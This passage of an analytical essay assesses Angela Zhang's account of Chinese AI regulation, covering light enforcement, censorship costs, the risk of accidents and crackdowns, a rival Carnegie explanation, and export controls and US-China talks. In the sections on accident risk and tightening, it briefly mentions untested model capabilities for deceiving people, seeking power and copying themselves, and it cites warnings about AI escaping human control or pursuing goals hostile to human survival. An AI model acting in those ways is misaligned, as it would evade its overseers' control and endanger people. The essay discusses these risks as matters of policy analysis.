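Zhang argues that light enforcement could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage because their rivals face more legal trouble. When she wrote, the EU was about to adopt its AI Act, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. She expected EU officials to enforce it rigorously, along with existing laws on data and platforms. Italy had already made OpenAI temporarily suspend ChatGPT in 2023, and authorities in several other European countries were examining it.

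The United States had no comprehensive AI law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of powerful models to share their safety test results, but did not make clear what would happen if the results were bad. Zhang thought that American companies had more to fear from private lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination. The threat of such lawsuits was already pushing OpenAI and others to pay news organisations for training material.

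The European side of Zhang's comparison has become more concrete. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe must also comply, and Zhang expected the advantage to shrink as Chinese companies expanded abroad.

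Developments in the United States have been more mixed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. That is several hundred thousand times the two Ultraman awards combined, though the cases are hardly comparable, since Anthropic's involved a huge number of books and the Ultraman cases a single character. But two federal judges in California found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). One of them added that such copying will often be illegal. Combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026. American developers still face much larger claims than Chinese developers do, but they may end up with a clearer right to train on copyrighted work than Zhang's argument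 assumes.

Zhang compares the legal risks in each place and infers that Chinese companies could benefit. This inference is reasonable, but she does not estimate how much money or time they save, and she largely leaves out the burden of censorship.

### What censorship costs

Critics who see Chinese regulation as a burden usually have in mind the work of censoring political content. Besides preventing dangerous or abusive answers, as developers everywhere must, Chinese developers have to keep their chatbots off a long list of political subjects, however cleverly users phrase their questions. The list can change, and developers have to repeat the work for every new model.

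The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) reported that Zhipu, when it filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, warned investors about the substantial burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations. Zhipu said it had to act as a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal. It also said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant, and that a failure might have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences". The warning suggests that Zhipu did not expect regulators to be lenient about content. It does not show that the burden is crippling, because companies going public tend to list every conceivable risk.

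According to Xinhua's official account of the 2026 campaign, Zhipu built a separate model to review content, partly to catch users who disguise what they want over several turns of conversation. Alibaba improved its system for matching digital fingerprints and blocking keywords. In Zhejiang, officials had companies run frequent repeat tests and improve how well their filters recognize meaning. This work takes engineers and scarce computing power that could have gone into making the models better.

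Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times that OpenAI and Alibaba face quite different legal requirements for testing before release. He said Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection, while California's new law requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills many people. The newspaper itself judged that Chinese companies must comply with more regulations than their global competitors. This is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies having an overall regulatory advantage, even if regulators seldom punish them for anything except content.

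In her commentary in the Taipei Times, Zhang acknowledged that approval brings costs and uncertainty, but saw no reason why companies with "deep pockets and strong capacity for compliance" would be deterred. She is probably right about Alibaba or Baidu, and the number of filed services suggests that many smaller companies also manage to comply. But a review system is expensive to build even for a company with few customers, so small developers bear a heavier burden relative to their size. In her article, Zhang herself lists the licensing requirement, along with the weak economy, among the reasons many Chinese start-ups were looking to establish themselves abroad.

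## Her warnings of accidents and later tightening

Light enforcement may help Chinese AI companies for now, but Zhang thinks it could do harm later. Dangerous systems that nobody has properly checked could cause serious accidents, and the government could crack down on the industry as abruptly as it did on internet companies in 2020. An accident might well lead to a crackdown, but either could happen without the other. A faulty system in a power plant could cause a disaster without leading to a campaign against AI developers, and the 2020 campaign did not begin with a disaster.

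### The dynamic pyramid model and the 2020 to 2022 crackdown

Both warnings draw on Zhang's dynamic pyramid model, which starts with officials' dependence on their superiors. When the leadership favours an industry, she explained to The Wire China, an agency that punishes it risks seeming disloyal, so agencies do too little. When the leadership signals a campaign, holding back becomes risky, so agencies do too much as they compete to show loyalty and to defend or enlarge their jurisdiction. Few checks and balances restrain them in either phase, and Chinese companies are unusually cooperative with regulators.

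In the model, the market is "fragile" because investors do not believe technology companies can resist the government, so a single bad signal can make share prices plummet. The government then eases off to restore confidence, and the cycle can begin again.

Zhang's main example is consumer technology. From the early 2010s the leadership wanted online shopping, payments and similar businesses to grow, and in 2015 it adopted an "Internet Plus" plan that Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, had first proposed. Competitors such as JD.com complained about Alibaba, but regulators seldom acted. In another interview, Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang said that officials also avoided reviewing mergers involving VIEs, because the legality of these offshore structures was uncertain. Alibaba and Tencent could therefore buy other companies with little scrutiny for over a decade,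 and by then restoring competition was extremely difficult.

Ant Group, the payments company that grew out of Alibaba, was the turning point. Two financial conglomerates, Anbang and the Tomorrow Group, had failed under opaque, highly concentrated ownership, and the central bank feared that Ant would be next. The bank began tightening its rules for financial technology in 2018 and drafted more in the summer of 2020. Meanwhile, Ant was rushing to list on the stock market at a valuation of about $320 billion, more than J.P. Morgan's. The authorities halted the listing at the last minute.

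Other agencies soon joined in. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) lists a $2.8 billion antitrust fine for Alibaba, a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it went public in the United States, and the near destruction of the private tutoring industry. Project Syndicate put the companies' total loss of market value at more than $1 trillion.

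Zhang thinks the government had strong, legitimate reasons to act in each case and that the Party was not simply attacking private business, but that the government acted too late and then went too far. The crackdown hardly changed competition, and the new data rules hurt small companies most because they could least afford to comply. Regulators then eased off, but investors remained nervous. In December 2023 the video game regulator published draft rules. Lawyers had already seen most of them, but the market reacted so badly that Zhang thought every agency would have to be extremely cautious from then on.

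Zhang's model explains this episode well, as expected, because she developed it from the same events. The central bank fits the model slightly less well, because it had been trying to restrain financial technology for two years before the campaign began. Evidently some agencies act early when a danger falls clearly within their own mission. This matters for AI because the CAC has a similar mission, to control information.

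### How leniency could lead to accidents

Zhang's argument about accidents begins with the Interim Measures' exemption for services not offered to the public. She thinks it leaves much industrial use, experimentation and research largely unregulated. To show the size of the gap, she cites Robin Li, Baidu's founder, who said that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models by January 2024 but only about 40 had regulatory approval.

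The other 198 models were not necessarily unsafe or illegal. Many may have been research models or internal tools that needed no approval, and others may have been waiting for it. Li's count of approvals may also be low, since Singer and Sheehan report that 64 generative AI services were filed with the CAC in 2023. Zhang acknowledged to The Wire China that exempt systems can still break the laws on data, privacy and intellectual property. Li's figures are still enough to support her argument, because they show that the regulator had not examined most Chinese models.

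Even when the CAC does examine a model, Zhang thinks it looks for the wrong things. The security assessment and the draft technical standard behind it focus on information control, although companies use generative AI for much more than producing content. She adds that leading Chinese models comparable to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had not undergone rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, seeking power or copying themselves. Their developers had done nothing to make them behave safely beyond the standard training on human ratings of their answers. Competition was making safety a lower priority, and ethics reviews relied heavily on institutions policing themselves.

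This part of her argument needs updating. Singer and Sheehan report that around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments much like those made by companies from around the world in Seoul the year before. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, started a few weeks later. On 14 September 2026 the authorities released the third version of a national AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), it revises the classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative countermeasures. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of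 the same dangers that worried researchers at the American developer Anthropic.

The Chinese government therefore thinks of AI safety as more than censorship. But commitments and recommendations are not evidence that companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, or that anyone stops a release when the results are bad. The official checks that Singer and Sheehan describe are still mostly about content. Specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on whether they answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. Zhang's premise may still be true of much of the actual testing, though it is out of date as a description of policy.

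Zhang argues that in a rigid hierarchy, bad news can take a long time to reach the people who can act on it. Regulators tend to wait until a problem has become serious, when changing course is expensive and the damage may be hard to reverse. She calls the result a regulatory lag and sees the same pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortages, the property market and the falling birth rate. Mobilising all of society behind AI could make the lag worse by overriding regulators' professional judgement.

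The record on AI is more mixed. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, which is fast for any country. Senior leaders also know of the general danger. Xi told a Politburo study session in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks. In November 2026, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers took it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

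But people can know that AI is dangerous in general without hearing that a particular model has failed a test. Chatbots and feeds have millions of users who complain in public, so faults in these systems are hard to hide. A fault in a factory's control system may be known only to a few engineers and a local official who has promised his superiors an AI success. Zhang's argument is much stronger for systems like the factory's, which the Interim Measures often leave out.

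Powerful AI can go wrong anywhere, so Zhang also needs to show that China is more prone to accidents than other countries. She relies on Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that China has a relaxed attitude to technological hazards and a poor record of managing crises. This is reasonable ground for concern, but it is an analogy from other technologies, and Zhang does not describe a serious AI accident in China that slow reporting made worse.

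### What she predicted about a crackdown

In spring 2024, Zhang told The Wire China that AI was "just at the very beginning of the cycle" and that regulators would tend to do too little. In an interview that year with Zeyi Yang of *MIT Technology Review*, she said that misuse of AI that threatened social stability could lead regulators to tighten their approach. Her article explains that this had not happened yet because the harms AI could cause, including job losses, discrimination, misinformation and breaches of privacy, had not become an immediate or significant threat to social and political stability.

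The forecast is conditional and has no date, which makes it hard to prove wrong. The lenient period for consumer technology lasted most of a decade, so the absence of a comparable AI crackdown by late 2026 is not much evidence against her forecast.

Zhang also gives a reason to expect no crackdown soon. Regulators have a "painful memory" of the last one, which hurt entrepreneurs and scared investors away, so they will be more reluctant to act. This reluctance makes her warning of accidents more serious, because if regulators hesitate for fear of another market panic, they will let problems grow for longer.

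### Whether tightening has begun

China has added many AI rules since Zhang made her forecast. In March 2025, regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. These rules add detail to an existing duty under the deep synthesis rules.

The measures on human-like AI of 10 April 2026 go further because they address emotional dependence, a harm that has little to do with the Party's control of information. The University of Cologne blog describes an 18-year-old who spent 7,000 yuan (about $1,000) over four months on clothes for an AI boyfriend, and an 84-year-old woman who talked to an AI character for ten hours a day and wrote it love letters. Such attachments do not threaten social stability, so in this case the authorities did not wait for the kind of crisis one would expect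 from Zhang's model.

The leadership's guidance became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) reported that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to control AI risks, and noted that the technology was outpacing existing laws. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that Chen named six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. In Zhang's model, other agencies may take such a warning from a senior security official as a signal.

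In October 2026 the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, promised in guidance to keep AI risks in check. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) added that China was warning against reckless technology investment while it pursued self-reliance. Two weeks later the State Council's General Office published guidelines on AI and employment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reported that they contain 18 tasks, including a mechanism to assess the risks to jobs and an early warning system. Zhang lists job losses among the harms that had not yet threatened stability, and here the government was at least planning for them. But the guidelines are also meant to create jobs by spreading AI through the economy.

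A comprehensive national AI law would be a bigger step. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023, and Zhang thought drafting and consultation could take years. Singer and Sheehan found in 2025 that the government had delayed the law and was changing existing rules incrementally instead.

None of this looks much like the campaign of 2020 to 2022, when many agencies acted within months of one another against the country's best-known companies. That campaign brought record fines and a cancelled listing, and investors fled. The recent AI rules each deal with a fairly narrow problem. The CAC's campaigns of 2025 and 2026 removed thousands of products, but mostly small ones. The closest thing to a clampdown on a leading developer is the treatment of DeepSeek. Singer and Sheehan mention reports that officials in Zhejiang screened its investors and told headhunters to leave its staff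 alone, and that some employees had to hand in their passports. The purpose seems to have been to keep a valuable company's secrets in the country rather than to punish it.

The steady growth in rules does not fit the "too little, then too much" pattern well. Regulators mostly left internet companies alone for years, but they have intervened in AI almost every year since 2021. If they keep dealing with problems one at a time, pressure for a sudden correction may be lower. But agencies also have a large set of rules that they rarely use against big companies, and they could enforce those rules without writing new ones if the leadership ever wanted a campaign.

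### A rival explanation of the swings

Singer and Sheehan, both at the Carnegie Endowment, explain the swings differently. They argue that China tightens control when its leaders feel technologically strong and the economy is growing well, and loosens it when they feel behind and need growth. Their paper divides AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Technological confidence | Economy | AI policy |
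|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown, rules on recommendation and deep synthesis |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softened rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak, with AI start-up funding down by almost half in early 2025 | Wider adoption of AI, labelling rules, more control over leading researchers |

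Zhang would look for a scandal or a threat to stability as the trigger for tightening, while Singer and Sheehan would look at how confident the leadership feels. On their account, a great success by a Chinese company might lead to tighter control even if nothing had gone wrong. They also suggest that misuse might alarm the Party less than one would think, because a chatbot gives a forbidden answer about Tiananmen to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

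I think the two explanations work best together, because the Carnegie account helps explain when the leadership changes direction and Zhang's helps explain why agencies then overreact.

The Carnegie account also has weaknesses. It rests on only four periods. The paper suggests that growth and confidence moved together, but in the first period growth was strong and confidence was not. Since 2025 the two have pointed in opposite directions, so the account could fit almost any policy. The mix of support and gradual tightening since then is roughly what one would expect from a confident government with a weak economy, but Zhang's cautious regulators might have done the same.

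### Cooperation with China and the dispute over chips

Zhang doubts that China's own institutions will catch dangers in time, so she wants international rules and cooperation to compensate. She thinks mixing ideology with AI safety is a serious mistake, and cites former British prime minister Liz Truss's objection to inviting China to the 2023 AI safety summit as an example. She believes the top priority for cooperation between the United States and China should be to stop advanced AI systems from spreading.

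She sees American chip export controls as an obstacle to this. The controls encourage China to become self-sufficient, which leaves the United States knowing less about Chinese AI and less able to reduce its risks. When Washington tightened them in October 2023, Huawei and others developed their own versions of Nvidia's chips, and industry analysts called the ban "a huge gift" to Huawei. Zhang therefore urges the United States to reassess the controls.

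Her own warnings support a powerful reply, which is that selling Chinese developers more computing power could make an accident more likely if they neglect safety and their government reacts late. Supporters of the controls also see the American lead as protection. The Financial Times's *China's own Mythos is coming* argues that AI models are now the decisive tools of attack and defence in cyberspace, and that the security of the United States and its allies depends on making their lead over China as large as possible.

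The evidence on whether the controls work is mixed. Singer and Sheehan judge that the first round had a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But they think a shortage of good chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next model. Differing priorities were also an obstacle to cooperation. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about safety, while the Chinese sent a delegation more focused on foreign affairs, and the talks stalled. Zhang makes a good case that the controls have drawbacks, but she does not show that relaxing them would lead China to share more about its models.

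In April 2026, Zhang wrote again with S. Alex Yang of London Business School, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Anthropic's Mythos model will make every country more vulnerable to economic disruption*, Yang and Zhang argue that being ahead in AI does not make the United States safe. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair them all. Repairs also need budgets, staff and approval, and can take months or years in large organisations, so a weaker foreign model could still do great damage with a flaw that Mythos missed.

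Yang and Zhang added that an attack on one country would hurt the others. If hackers paralysed China's energy system and its factories shut down, the rest of the world would run short of medicines and industrial parts, as it did early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They hoped that this prospect of "mutual assured economic disruption" would persuade both governments to negotiate, and urged Trump and Xi to put the issue at the top of their agenda in May.

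In 2024 Zhang worried mainly about accidents in China, but the danger in this article comes from an American model. This strengthens her case for talks, which no longer depends on China being the more careless country. Her case still does not fully answer the argument for keeping a lead, because the country with the best model can at least start repairing its software first. The prospect of shared economic losses would also do little to deter criminals, or a state that trades little with China or the United States.

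Both governments have since moved some way towards the talks she wanted. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, write that China and the United States have announced the resumption of their official dialogue on AI. In November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.
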